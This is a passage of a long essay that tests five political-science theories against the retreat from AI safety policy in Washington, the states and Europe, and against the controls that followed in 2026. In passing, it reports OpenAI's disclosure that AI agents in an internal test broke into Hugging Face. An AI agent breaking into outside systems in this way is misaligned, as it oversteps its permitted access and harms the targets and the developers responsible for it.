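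In *Paradigms and Paradox*, Blyth argues that Hall's theory has a deeper problem, because it combines two incompatible accounts of learning. In one, policymakers revise their beliefs as evidence of failure builds up. In the other, evidence has no fixed meaning until someone persuades people how to interpret it. Blyth points out that the 2008 global financial crisis should have brought a third-order change and did not, which he takes as support for the second account. In the American reversal, officials reordered their goals without any comparable failure, which also suggests that evidence alone doesn't determine whether goals change. But persuasion seems to have played little part either, as the people who carried out the change had mostly agreed with it before they took office.

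In Hall's last stage, supporters of a new paradigm change the everyday routines of government so that even officials who never chose the ideas work by them. Thatcher did this partly by promoting civil servants who were sympathetic to monetarism or willing to go along with it. By the end of 2025, the Trump administration had partly done the same, giving scientists new instructions and CAISI a new remit. But CAISI's main routine was still testing frontier models under voluntary agreements, which it had learned to do as a safety institute.

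## Which theory best fits the speed and pattern of the change

A fairer comparison applies all five explanations to the same facts, since choosing only the facts that suit one of them makes it easy to defend. It also needs a rule for how much each fact should count, because there is no second retreat to compare this one with.

### Testing causes within a single case

Political scientists call this kind of work process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence, often about how events unfolded over time. Two of the tests Collier describes matter most here.

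A hypothesis must pass a hoop test to survive. If detectives suspect a man of a murder in London, they can drop him if he was in Paris that night. Finding that he was in London would add little to the case against him, because millions of other people were there too. A smoking-gun test strongly confirms a hypothesis that passes it. A witness who saw the man holding the gun beside the body would nearly prove his guilt, but the lack of such a witness would not clear him. Collier also describes "straws in the wind", weaker evidence that only makes a hypothesis somewhat more or less likely, and "doubly decisive" evidence, which confirms one hypothesis and eliminates the others.

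Some hoop tests are harder to pass than others. Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, illustrates this with Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen's claim that women have relatively high status in the Indian state of Kerala. If so, women there should be more literate and live longer than women elsewhere in India, and they do. Few poor regions would pass that test, so passing it gives the claim considerable support. Mahoney also warns that a test is only as good as the general rule behind it. When the rule describes a tendency instead of a necessity, a hoop test becomes a straw-in-the-wind test. Most of the rules in the four theories describe tendencies.

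Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, puts numbers on the same idea. Suppose an analyst is 40 percent confident in an explanation. A certain piece of evidence has a 20 percent chance of turning up if the explanation is true and a 5 percent chance if it is false. If the evidence turns up, Bayes' theorem gives the analyst's new confidence:

(0.40 × 0.20) ÷ (0.40 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.05) = 0.73

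If it does not turn up, confidence falls only to 0.36. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two chances, here four to one. Evidence that fits a theory can therefore still count against it if it fits a rival better.

The revocation of Biden's order is an example. Suppose the baseline and business power are the only explanations considered, and both start out equally likely. Under the baseline, the chance of a first-day revocation might be 70 percent, because the party had promised one. Under business power it might be 10 percent, because nothing in the theory favors that day over any other. A first-day revocation is compatible with business power, but it would lower the probability of that explanation from 50 percent to 12.5 percent. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies whenever an event is more likely under one theory than under another.

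The calculation assumes that only one explanation can be true. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, argues that explanations in social science very rarely exclude one another. Two causes may each contribute independently, or they may produce an outcome only together. Zaks re-examined a study of the Fashoda crisis, a confrontation between Britain and France in Sudan in 1898, and found that the same evidence could support new and sometimes contradictory conclusions once the rival explanations were allowed to overlap. If AI investors helped persuade Republicans to promise the repeal, business power and the baseline each partly explain the first day, and the calculation understates the support for business power.

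### The same facts for all five

Different causes can produce the same general kind of outcome, but Wang (2026) argues that the details usually differ depending on the cause. The table below therefore compares six features of the retreat with what each explanation would lead one to expect. "Predicted" means that the explanation gives a reason to expect the feature. "Allowed" means that it is compatible with both the feature and its opposite. "Contradicted" means that at least part of the feature conflicts with what the explanation implies. The entries are judgements, and another analyst could reasonably change several of them.

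| Feature of the retreat | Baseline | Punctuated equilibrium | Advocacy coalitions | Business power | Ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation within hours | Predicted | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Testing body kept but renamed | Allowed | Predicted | Allowed | Allowed | Predicted |
| Congress passes neither a moratorium nor a safety law | Allowed | Predicted | Allowed | Contradicted | Allowed |
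| States legislate in weaker form | Allowed | Allowed | Predicted | Allowed | Allowed |
| Movement before the election | Contradicted | Allowed | Contradicted | Predicted | Predicted |
| Movement in London and Brussels | Contradicted | Allowed | Allowed | Predicted | Allowed |

Adding up the columns would be a mistake, because the rows differ in importance and some tests are much harder than others. Some explanations are also mainly about when policy changes, while others are about where a change takes hold or what replaces the old policy.

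### Speed

The baseline explains the date of the revocation better than its rivals do. Republicans had promised in their platform to revoke the order, and Trump did so on his first day in office. Historically, such an order had only about a one in five chance of being revoked during the next presidential term, so this was a demanding test in Mahoney's sense. Together, the written promise and the first-day revocation are close to smoking-gun evidence that the election set the date.

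All four theories allow for a change on 20 January, but none predicts that date. Punctuated equilibrium implies that sudden changes will happen, but not when. The advocacy coalition framework suggests that a federal programme becomes vulnerable once its supporters lose the White House, but the change could follow within a day or after two years. Business power gives no particular reason for a change on 20 January. The ideational account fits a quick start after an election, as in Hall's British example, but only if a long record of policy failure came first.

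Some of the change came before the election, which counts against the baseline. Besides the French reversal of 2023, Sullivan's speech and the California veto, there was a small sign at the Seoul summit of May 2024. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of the language of AI executives, notes that sixteen companies made safety commitments there while governments added innovation to the agenda. The study describes the addition as an early hint of the change of consensus that followed in Paris. Such hints are easy to find in hindsight, though, and a summit can discuss innovation without giving up on safety. The study also puts global AI funding at more than $100 billion in 2024, which is stronger evidence that commercial pressure was rising before the election was decided.

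Business power theory predicts this early movement because governments of any party want investment. Theories based on ideas also predict it, because officials usually change how they describe a problem before they change the rules. Punctuated equilibrium is consistent with it, since public attention had already fallen from its 2023 peak.

The advocacy coalition framework fits less well, because it predicts that basic positions last for a decade or more. France reversed its position without a change of president. In Colorado, Governor Jared Polis signed one of the main US state AI laws in 2024, and by August 2025 he supported a federal moratorium on such laws, as Kraus reports. Both reversals may have happened because AI policy is a new field, but accepting that explanation means giving up the framework's most distinctive claim.

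The early movement was mostly in tone and bargaining position, and no federal duty ended before January 2025. The baseline explains the break but not the drift that led up to it. Kraus similarly sees the Trump administration's influence as the main force behind the international shift but says it cannot explain the shift alone, partly because France was questioning the EU's liability directive well before Trump's election.

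### Pattern

The retreat went furthest in the federal executive branch, stalled in Congress, did not happen in some states, and spread to parts of Europe. A theory has to explain why the same pressure had different results in these places.

Punctuated equilibrium predicts that Congress would not pass a safety law or a moratorium, but this is weak evidence for the theory because Congress passes very few AI bills in any year. The baseline is also consistent with this result, because a president can't legislate alone.

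Fear of losing investment would explain why Congress passed no safety law, but business power theory also predicts that Congress would protect developers from state rules, and the Senate removed the clause that did so. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* explains Marsha Blackburn's change of mind about the clause. She warned that it could weaken protections for children, creators and conservative groups, and she wanted federal laws on children's online safety and on privacy in place before states were blocked from regulating. These reasons have little to do with how much AI companies invest. They are compatible with the coalition framework, and with ideational accounts because she defined the problem as one of protection, though neither theory would have predicted the vote.

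State legislation is the strongest evidence for the advocacy coalition framework. Its fourth hypothesis implies that safety laws survive where their supporters still govern. Survival alone would be weak evidence, because states seldom repeal a law within a year of passing it, but California and New York took the less common step of passing new laws while the federal government was moving the other way. The framework also predicts that sponsors will compromise on the details, as they did.

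The other explanations are compatible with the state laws. The baseline explains why the laws survived but not why they took a weaker form. Punctuated equilibrium theory predicts that campaigners will look for friendlier institutions, but not that they will succeed there. Business power explains why the laws were weakened better than why they passed, and an idea such as "opportunity" is as compatible with a duty to publish a safety framework as with no duty at all.

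Europe is the hardest part of the pattern to explain. Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* (2025) reported British and EU changes within days of Vance's speech in Paris and left open whether the Trump administration had caused them. There is evidence both ways. Kraus describes a February order in which Trump planned tariffs and other measures against foreign rules he considered unfair to American companies, and says his administration lobbied against the AI Act. But AI Central's *Becoming Ungovernable* traces the EU's effort to simplify its rules to European leaders' Budapest declaration of November 2024, before Trump took office. Chatham House, a British think tank, blames industry pressure as well as fear of an American backlash.

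The baseline can explain these decisions only by adding American pressure, which turns it into a theory of foreign influence. The business power theory predicts that governments that want investment will shift policy, whichever party is in office. Punctuated equilibrium is consistent with these shifts because governments may copy one another. The coalition framework is also consistent with them because each jurisdiction has its own contest between coalitions. An explanation based on ideas is possible too, although Britain and Vance gave different reasons in Paris.

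Analysts also disagree about how much European policy changed. Csernatoni (2025), in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes a deregulatory shift that threatens the EU's credibility as a standard-setter. Tech Policy Press' *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy* treats Britain as an exception to the general reversal, because the Labour government seemed to be mostly keeping the safety commitments the Conservatives made in 2023. If that is right, British policy changed less than the business power theory predicted.

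Counting every European step as separate support for whichever theory predicts it can overstate the evidence, for reasons Bennett explains. Suppose that three findings are each one and a half times as likely if a theory is true as if it is false. One of them raises an analyst's confidence from 40 to 50 percent, and all three raise it to 69 percent, but only if the findings are independent. If one wholly determines the others, the others add nothing. The refusal to sign in Paris, the withdrawal of the liability directive and the renaming of the British institute came within a single week, and governments often save announcements for a summit, so the three probably count as one or two pieces of evidence.

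### Content

The best guide to the new policy's purpose is its treatment of the American testing body. The Commerce Department kept the body but, as the German Marshall Fund reports, replaced its mission of advancing "the science of AI safety" with one of evaluating and enhancing American innovation.

Punctuated equilibrium predicts that new institutions will outlast the burst of attention that created them, but it doesn't explain the new mission. Ideational theories do predict the new mission, because officials who define the problem as competition will use an existing body for that purpose. The baseline, the coalition framework and business power are all consistent with the result, because Trump could have closed the body or kept it, his coalition had the authority to do either, and voluntary tests put little burden on developers.

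As with the testing body, the Trump administration kept the council of federal AI officers but changed its purpose. Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* compares the council under Biden and Trump. It finds that the two versions appear to differ in governance model, purpose and personnel, and that each administration organised federal AI policy around a different main aim. Under Biden, agencies were to adopt AI through structured risk management, with minimum safeguards for uses that affected rights or safety. The comparison of personnel is less secure, because the study classifies Biden's members by the job they held before joining and Trump's by the job they hold now, which could explain part of the difference.

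The end of the company reports fits the ideational account less well. Dislike of Democrats' views on equity gave officials no reason to leave out reports on security and dangerous capabilities. The belief that government should leave developers alone explains this better, and the people who took office already held it.

The ideational and coalition theories are hard to separate on content. Sabatier's policy core beliefs are ideas, and the coalition framework adds a claim about who holds them and how those people gain power. If ideas alone caused the change, some officials who had supported safety rules should have changed their minds, whereas the coalition theory predicts that new people with long-held beliefs replaced them. The evidence from Washington favours replacement. Polis may have changed his mind, and Newsom may have moved in the opposite direction, but neither worked for the federal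 government.

### A combined account

Researchers disagree about whether to choose a single best theory. Howlett et al. (2016) complain that many studies promote one model of policymaking over another, as "dueling analytical frameworks". In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Cairney (2013) writes that researchers can merge several theories into one, keep them separate and learn something different from each, or set them against one another and choose. He doubts that such a "shoot-out" can be neutral, because how researchers tell the story of a case influences which theory seems to explain it. For example, the baseline seems to explain the retreat well if the account begins on inauguration day, but poorly if it begins with France in 2023.

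Published work on AI policy shows some ways to combine theories. Schiff's *Looking through a policy window* combines Kingdon's theory of policy windows with two competing approaches to innovation policy. One stresses economic and geopolitical goals and relies on experts, and the other stresses social goals and public participation. Kingdon's theory helps explain how issues reach the agenda, and the two approaches help explain what policymakers then do about them. Jacobson and colleagues draw on several theories to identify four triggers of party conflict over AI: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy field the issue joins.

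In *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety*, written for the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, Reddy (2026) diagrams causes that feed back on one another. The diagram starts from "creative insecurity", Mark Taylor's term in *The Politics of Innovation* for the way outside threats push rival domestic groups to unite behind science and technology.

Insecurity drives two loops in the diagram. In the first, governments adopt industrial policies, which attract investment and raise AI capabilities. Rival countries then feel less secure and do the same. In the second, insecure governments refuse binding international commitments, so agreements become weaker and less credible, and nobody feels safer. In a third loop, which works against both, visible harm leads the public to demand rules, but the harm appears slowly, and lobbying grows along with investment.

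The diagram is a good summary of why so many governments moved in one direction, but it is less useful for explaining the retreat itself. Nothing in it depends on an election, so it can't account for the date or for the difference between Washington and Sacramento. The arrows also have no sizes, so no outcome could prove the diagram wrong. Weaker rules can be explained by stronger reinforcing loops, and tighter rules by a stronger third loop. Reddy discloses that he used an AI model, Claude, to brainstorm the diagram, which is best read as a set of hypotheses.

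A stronger combined account would attribute the timing of the change to the election and the Republican pledge. It would attribute the ease of the change to Congress's failure to legislate, which left the reporting duty in an executive order that a president could revoke alone. Both mattered, since a new president could not have ended a statutory duty on his first day, and the order would probably have survived under Harris.

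Policy moved away from AI safety because governments wanted AI investment and feared falling behind other countries. Both motives had begun to affect governments of several parties before the 2024 election, and they probably would have softened American policy even if the Democrats had won. The beliefs of the coalition that took office determined which duties ended, and the association between AI safety and Biden's work on equity determined which research suffered most. The retreat stopped where that coalition lacked authority, above all in California and New York.

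This account draws on all five explanations, which makes it easy to agree with and hard to test. The baseline alone is enough to explain what Trump did on his first day, and the other factors would add complexity without improving the fit. They are worth including only if the aim is to explain the whole retreat, including its limits and its European part.

### Evidence that would refute it

Several discoveries would break one part of the account or another, and some of them are possible with records that already exist:

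- Commerce Department files might show that BIS had stopped asking companies for reports in late 2024. The election would then not have set the date.
- Papers from London or Brussels might show that officials intended to keep their policies until Washington demanded changes. American pressure would then replace the wish for investment as the main cause in Europe.
- The review that Trump ordered in January 2025 might show that officials chose what to cut by its cost to developers, and paid no attention to which party favoured it. The claim about equity would then fail.
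- California or New York might repeal the core of its AI law without a change of government or federal compulsion. The claim about where the retreat stopped would then fail.

If the account is right, governments that depend heavily on attracting AI investment should also have softened their policies more than others, whether or not power changed hands. A study of twenty or thirty governments could test this. If changes of government predicted the softening and dependence on investment did not, the direction of the change would have come from elections.

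### What one episode can support

Eighteen of the thirty entries in the table are "allowed" because the theories are flexible. Punctuated equilibrium and ideas are the only columns with no contradictions, but these two theories also rule out the least, so they are unlikely to fail a test. The baseline has two contradictions partly because it makes the clearest claims, and counting only failures would penalize it for being precise.

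The combined account is also too flexible, because it has about as many parts as there are facts to explain. With a single case, nobody can estimate how much each part contributed or rule out that a different set of five factors would fit as well. The account should be tested on events that played no part in building it, some of which have already happened. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic received government approval for their latest models before wide release. A change of president can't explain this, because the same president had ended the reporting duty.

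Much of the evidence also comes from interested parties. Sacks had reason to stress growth, and European commissioners had reason to deny that they were giving in to Trump. Company statements are no more reliable as a guide to motive. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* points out that AI companies spent 2023 insisting they wanted regulation, which makes their later objections hard to interpret. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so its choice of evidence needs similar care.

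The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026) includes an account by a member of Canada's task force on AI strategy. This person was one of the four members, out of thirty, who focused on safety, and was struck by how quickly opinion had changed. The account is good evidence about one committee, but it isn't enough to establish whether the other twenty-six had changed their minds or the government had simply invited different people. The choice between the coalition and ideational theories depends on which of these happened.

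## What each theory says about undoing the retreat

In 2026 the federal government took back some control over frontier models, although Trump was still president. That year's events are a first test of the combined account and of what each explanation implies about undoing the retreat.

### What counts as undoing it, and what lasts

Undoing the retreat could mean restoring the measure Trump ended, a legal duty on every large developer to report its training runs and safety tests. It could also mean restoring the purpose of that measure, an outside check on dangerous models, by other means. Either policy would be durable if its core survived after the people who adopted it lost power.

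In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik follows several American reforms for years after Congress passed them to see which lasted. In 1986 Congress cut tax rates and closed loopholes, but later raised rates and added new tax breaks. The airline deregulation of 1978 lasted. Congress abolished the board that had controlled fares and routes, so opponents had no agency to win back, and airlines rebuilt their networks around competition. In Patashnik's account, a reform lasts when it breaks up the institutions that served the old policy and leads people to make investments they would lose if the reform ended.

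Paul Pierson, Hacker's co-author on business power, had earlier argued in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) that large programmes create their own defenders, because recipients plan their lives around the benefits and organise to keep them. The book compares Ronald Reagan's cuts with Margaret Thatcher's. Reagan could not cut Social Security deeply because tens of millions of Americans already drew pensions from it, but Thatcher sharply reduced Britain's earnings-related state pension, which had started only in 1978 and had few pensioners to defend it.

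Biden's reporting duty was as exposed as that British pension, because nobody gained enough from it to fight for it.

The theories' founders did not apply them to AI, so the conditions in this table are inferences from their work.

| Explanation | What would have to happen for a reversal | Had it happened by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A president who wants the rules takes office | No; the next inauguration is in January 2029 |
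| Punctuated equilibrium | A new surge of attention reaches an institution that can act | Yes, from April |
| Advocacy coalitions | Supporters of safety rules gain authority, or a disaster shakes their opponents | Partly; Democrats won Congress but not the presidency |
| Business power | The government depends less on AI investment, or the public starts watching closely | Dependence grew, but so did public attention |
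| Ideas | Officials stop believing that developers need no outside check | Some did, but Trump did not |

### From Mythos to the limits of June

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for AI legislation. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists the framework's topics as children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education, none of which concerns dangerous capabilities.

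The next month Anthropic announced Mythos and restricted access to it. By July, *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) described a "remarkable shift" in how people in Washington discussed AI, most noticeable among Trump's officials, who had spent months dismissing the national security risks. Mythos may not be the only cause. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on these risks, also mentions OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in its newsletter *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*.

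The first result was the voluntary testing order that Trump signed on 2 June. The second, much harsher, came on 12 June, when the Commerce Department, whose export bureau had once collected the company reports, barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) gives the sequence. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies and security specialists working for allied governments. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone a day later. On 26 June the government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June the department lifted the remaining restrictions.

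Punctuated equilibrium explains these events better than the baseline, which gives no reason to expect any of them. Attention surged, and the government acted through the institution with the least friction, where one official could impose or withdraw a limit by letter. The speed of the withdrawal also fits the theory's account of such institutions, although the theory did not predict which way officials would turn.

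An ideational account explains the odd shape of the ban. Officials saw the danger in foreign access, and they used a new instrument to pursue the security paradigm's old goal. If they had feared that the models themselves were unsafe, they would have restricted Americans' access too. Instead, the ban shut out allied governments' testers, who might have found flaws, and left American users alone until Anthropic withdrew the models.

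Another possible explanation is the administration's dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation no American company had received before, and the two were fighting in court. The dispute may have made the administration quicker to restrict Anthropic's products. But it cannot explain why OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models that month, reportedly at the government's request.

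### A breach, a call to slow down and an accord

In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in one of its internal tests had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that by September members of both parties were proposing laws because they were concerned that developers were losing control of their models. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon then resigned and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him.

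Trump responded on Monday, 14 September. He called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that he also said the government already had adequate powers, which suggested that he would not sign a bill with new rules. AI-related shares fell around the world that day.

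The business power explanation can account for the government's refusal, even though the industry's own leaders had asked for restraint. Lindblom claimed that officials fear what investors will do, not that they obey executives, and investors sold as soon as the executives spoke. Trump was defending the industry's market value against its own leaders, which is close to a pure case of structural power. But he had opposed such rules long before, so his remarks would also fit a president who simply held to his beliefs.

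Culpepper's argument about public attention held up less well. If business loses when voters are watching, September should have gone badly for companies that opposed regulation. An AP-NORC poll that month found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a survey from earlier in the year in which 65 percent of respondents, and 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. On 25 September, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) called the administration "lonely" in opposing ground rules.

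Public attention produced an accord with no legal force. Trump signed it four days later with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP describes it as mainly voluntary steps, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, and says it did not rule out regulation later. The accord is some evidence that pressure had worked, since two weeks earlier Trump had treated the subject as a hoax. But it imposed less on developers than Biden's order had.

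On 4 October Trump announced a new "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that its members include Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. By November the Commerce Department's testing body had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an AP report published by PBS News, disclosed that a White House office had asked CAISSI's officials to report to it informally, which raised concerns about their independence.

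In 2025 Sacks, an investor, was in charge of AI policy, but by the autumn of 2026 an intelligence chief led the main new body. Hall treats a shift in who has authority over policy as part of how one paradigm replaces another. The policy itself has changed less. So far the new officials have inherited voluntary instruments, and there is no public evidence that they want compulsory ones.

### The November elections

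Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. They also took six governorships from Republicans, bringing their total to 30, and won full control of six more state governments.

AI helped them, although it is hard to say how much. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Because the question combined the two, the poll can't separate voters angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills from those afraid of rogue agents. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours and wants much stricter rules, ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the result.

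The most expensive contest over AI policy ended ambiguously. Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor and the first target of the super PAC Leading the Future, lost his Democratic primary in June. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same act and supports a moratorium on building data centres (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Bores had been polling in single digits before the group attacked him. The industry's money may have raised his profile, and it did not win the nomination for an opponent of AI rules.

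In the advocacy coalition framework's terms, the election moved formal authority towards supporters of safety rules but did not change control of the presidency, so undoing the retreat depends on the numbers in Congress. Democrats need four Republicans to reach the 60 Senate votes that most bills require. To override a veto, they need two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. That would take 11 Republican senators, a quarter of the party's total, and 31 House Republicans, just under a fifth.

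Wiblin thinks 60 votes are probably within reach but that a veto-proof majority for strong rules is not. He lists ways to work around a veto:

- pass measures popular enough in both parties to attract 70 or more senators, possibly including reports of incidents to Congress;
- attach provisions to bills the president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defence bill;
- block or delay nominees for jobs that involve AI;
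- hold hearings at which company staff must answer under oath.

In November the Republican Speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both supported using the defence bill to limit chip sales to China, after a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with a suspected Chinese agent. This is an easier test of the bill than safety duties would be, because both parties see China as a rival.

The framework also predicts that rules are most likely to come first in the six states that Democrats now fully control, where no Republican governor can veto a bill. Lau and colleagues likewise expect that states may move faster than Congress.

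### Where the bills stand

By early December no federal law on frontier AI had passed, and AP found no agreement on what a final bill should contain. The table lists the main proposals, the first two of which have been before House committees since 23 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes their progress, and the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* covers Anthropic's draft.

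| Proposal | Main provisions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Safety plans, incident reports and outside audits; the commerce secretary could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | In committee; its Democratic author is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to shut systems down; the Homeland Security Department could order them to | In committee; its author wants a vote before January |
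| SAFE AI Act | Safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models | Outline published on 19 November; no bill text |
| Senate draft under negotiation | A duty to take reasonable precautions, with government auditors | Unfinished when senators left to campaign |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluations; a federal judge could suspend a model at the Commerce Department's request | Shared privately with lawmakers in October |

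Friction is easy to see in the House. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena 2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved eleven AI bills in July and that none had reached the floor by mid-September. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the FRONTIER Act with Democrat Lori Trahan, hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Instead, Trahan began to rewrite the bill, and according to Lau and colleagues, she may go ahead without him.

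The proposals differ on state laws. The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in areas the bill covers, including outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary of 19 November proposed a federal "floor", which would override weaker state laws and leave stronger ones alone. The SAFE AI outline takes the same approach. In September, a coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which lobbies for AI safeguards, had asked Senate leaders for a floor, mandatory standards and independent audits.

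The Democrats' victory made this position easier to hold because they can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. They have less reason to give up state laws for Obernolte's support, and they can ask for more in a deal. But they cannot override a veto without 31 House Republicans, and each demand they add makes those votes harder to find.

The AI Kill Switch Act shows how a bill can fail to cover the event that inspired it. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers incidents outside structured testing and systems that companies offer to others. The breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

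### Restored policy or a new kind of control

The controls of 2026 differ from Biden's in almost every respect that matters to a developer.

| | Biden's order of 2023 | Controls of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | Voluntary agreements, and export controls in June |
| Companies covered | Any developer above a computing threshold | Those that volunteer; Anthropic alone under the June ban |
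| Timing | From the planning of a training run onwards | Mostly just before release |
| Power to stop a release | None | Used for 18 days |
| General legal duty on developers | Reporting, until January 2025 | None |

In June 2026 the federal government took an action against Anthropic that Biden's order never allowed, yet it has no general rule on what developers must do. Chatham House calls this "ad hoc government control" and argues that its unpredictability is bad for security and for investors. Developers knew which models they would have to report under Biden's order, but in 2026 they could not know which models would trigger a ban.

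The new controls also apply at a different point, just before release, and Chatham House notes that such restrictions do not slow or control development itself. A check before release would have come too late to prevent the July breach, because the model was still in internal testing. Biden's order called for continuing reports on security and red-team tests, which might have given officials some warning but would not have stopped the breach.

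So the 2023 policy did not return, and its purpose returned only in part. The baseline deserves more credit than the June ban alone suggests, because it correctly implies that no general duty comes back while Trump is president. But it is wrong about everything short of a general duty, including a ban stricter than any of Biden's measures. In March 2025, the Stimson Center forecast that Trump would end up with a framework much like Biden's. It was right that he would become interested in testing again, but wrong about the legal form.

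The theories fit events better in combination. Attention explains when the government acted in 2026, and the security paradigm explains what it chose to restrict. The governing coalition's continued opposition to general rules explains why the controls stayed voluntary or temporary. Dependence on AI investment might explain this equally well, and nothing that happened during the year helps decide between the two explanations.

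### Forecasts made before the events

It is easy to fit a theory to 2026 afterwards. Two writers made forecasts beforehand, and both relied on ideas close to the theories.

In 2025, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wrote *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* for the newsletter Transformer. She expected political interest to keep rising and falling, and suggested that "a stunning new capability or a high-profile AI failure" might revive it. Mythos was the first kind of event and the Hugging Face breach was the second. She also gave cyberattacks as an example of what governments should prepare for. Her foresight is impressive, but she offered this as one possibility, without a probability or firm date, so a quiet year would hardly have proved her wrong.

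She also advised advocates to write blueprints in advance and keep them for the right moment. The FRONTIER Act supports her advice, since it grew out of a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan published on 4 June, seven weeks before the breach became public. This fits the pattern Kingdon described, in which a solution is ready before the problem it is used to address. Hendrix cites lawyers at DLA Piper who think the draft drew on the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

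Leicht (2026), in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, made a riskier prediction by setting out a timetable early in the year. He expected deadlock until the November elections, a short window for legislation once the new Congress met, and then paralysis as the presidential primaries began in late 2027. He reasoned that Democrats could get any law they wanted on better terms by waiting.

He was right that Congress would pass nothing before the elections, although that is a safe forecast in most years. He was also right that Bores would probably lose, which he based on the crowded field. He expected little policy activity besides court battles before November, so he missed the year's most important federal actions. He was writing before Mythos and analyzing legislators, so he left out the executive branch, which can act most easily. He also assumed that majorities would stay thin.

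Leicht's forecasts for 2027 can't be judged yet. He thought Trump would probably sign a bill that Congress agreed on, because a veto would hurt Vance's presidential campaign. Trump's remarks in September suggest otherwise, but he made them before his party lost both chambers. Wiblin, writing after the elections, doubts that Trump or two-thirds of Congress will accept strong rules without another event at least as shocking as the breach and Coxon's resignation. If Congress enacts binding duties in 2027 without such an event, Leicht's forecast will have been better than Wiblin's, and punctuated equilibrium will seem less necessary to explain the new duties than a change in who controls Congress.

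### What would make new rules last

Under the baseline, undoing the retreat would take a statute, since letters to companies and the September accord are as easy to drop as an executive order. Most of the pending bills would solve this problem if they passed, but Trump's veto is the obstacle.

Punctuated equilibrium implies that a law with an expiry date is less likely to last than a permanent one. The June draft would have written the testing body into law and given it $300 million over three years. But its transparency and audit rules would have lapsed after those three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Friction protects a permanent law, because repealing it takes the same majorities as passing it, but works against a law that expires, because renewing it takes those majorities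 too. If Congress has a one in five chance of passing any law on frontier AI in a two-year term, a permanent law has at least a four in five chance of surviving the term, while a law due to expire has at most a one in five chance of renewal.

The coalition framework implies that a federal floor is better than a ceiling. If Congress replaced state laws with a single national standard, the next hostile government in Washington could weaken every rule at once. With a floor, the coalitions that govern California and New York could keep their own laws, as they did in 2025. A floor would be harder to pass, however, because industry would have less reason to support it.

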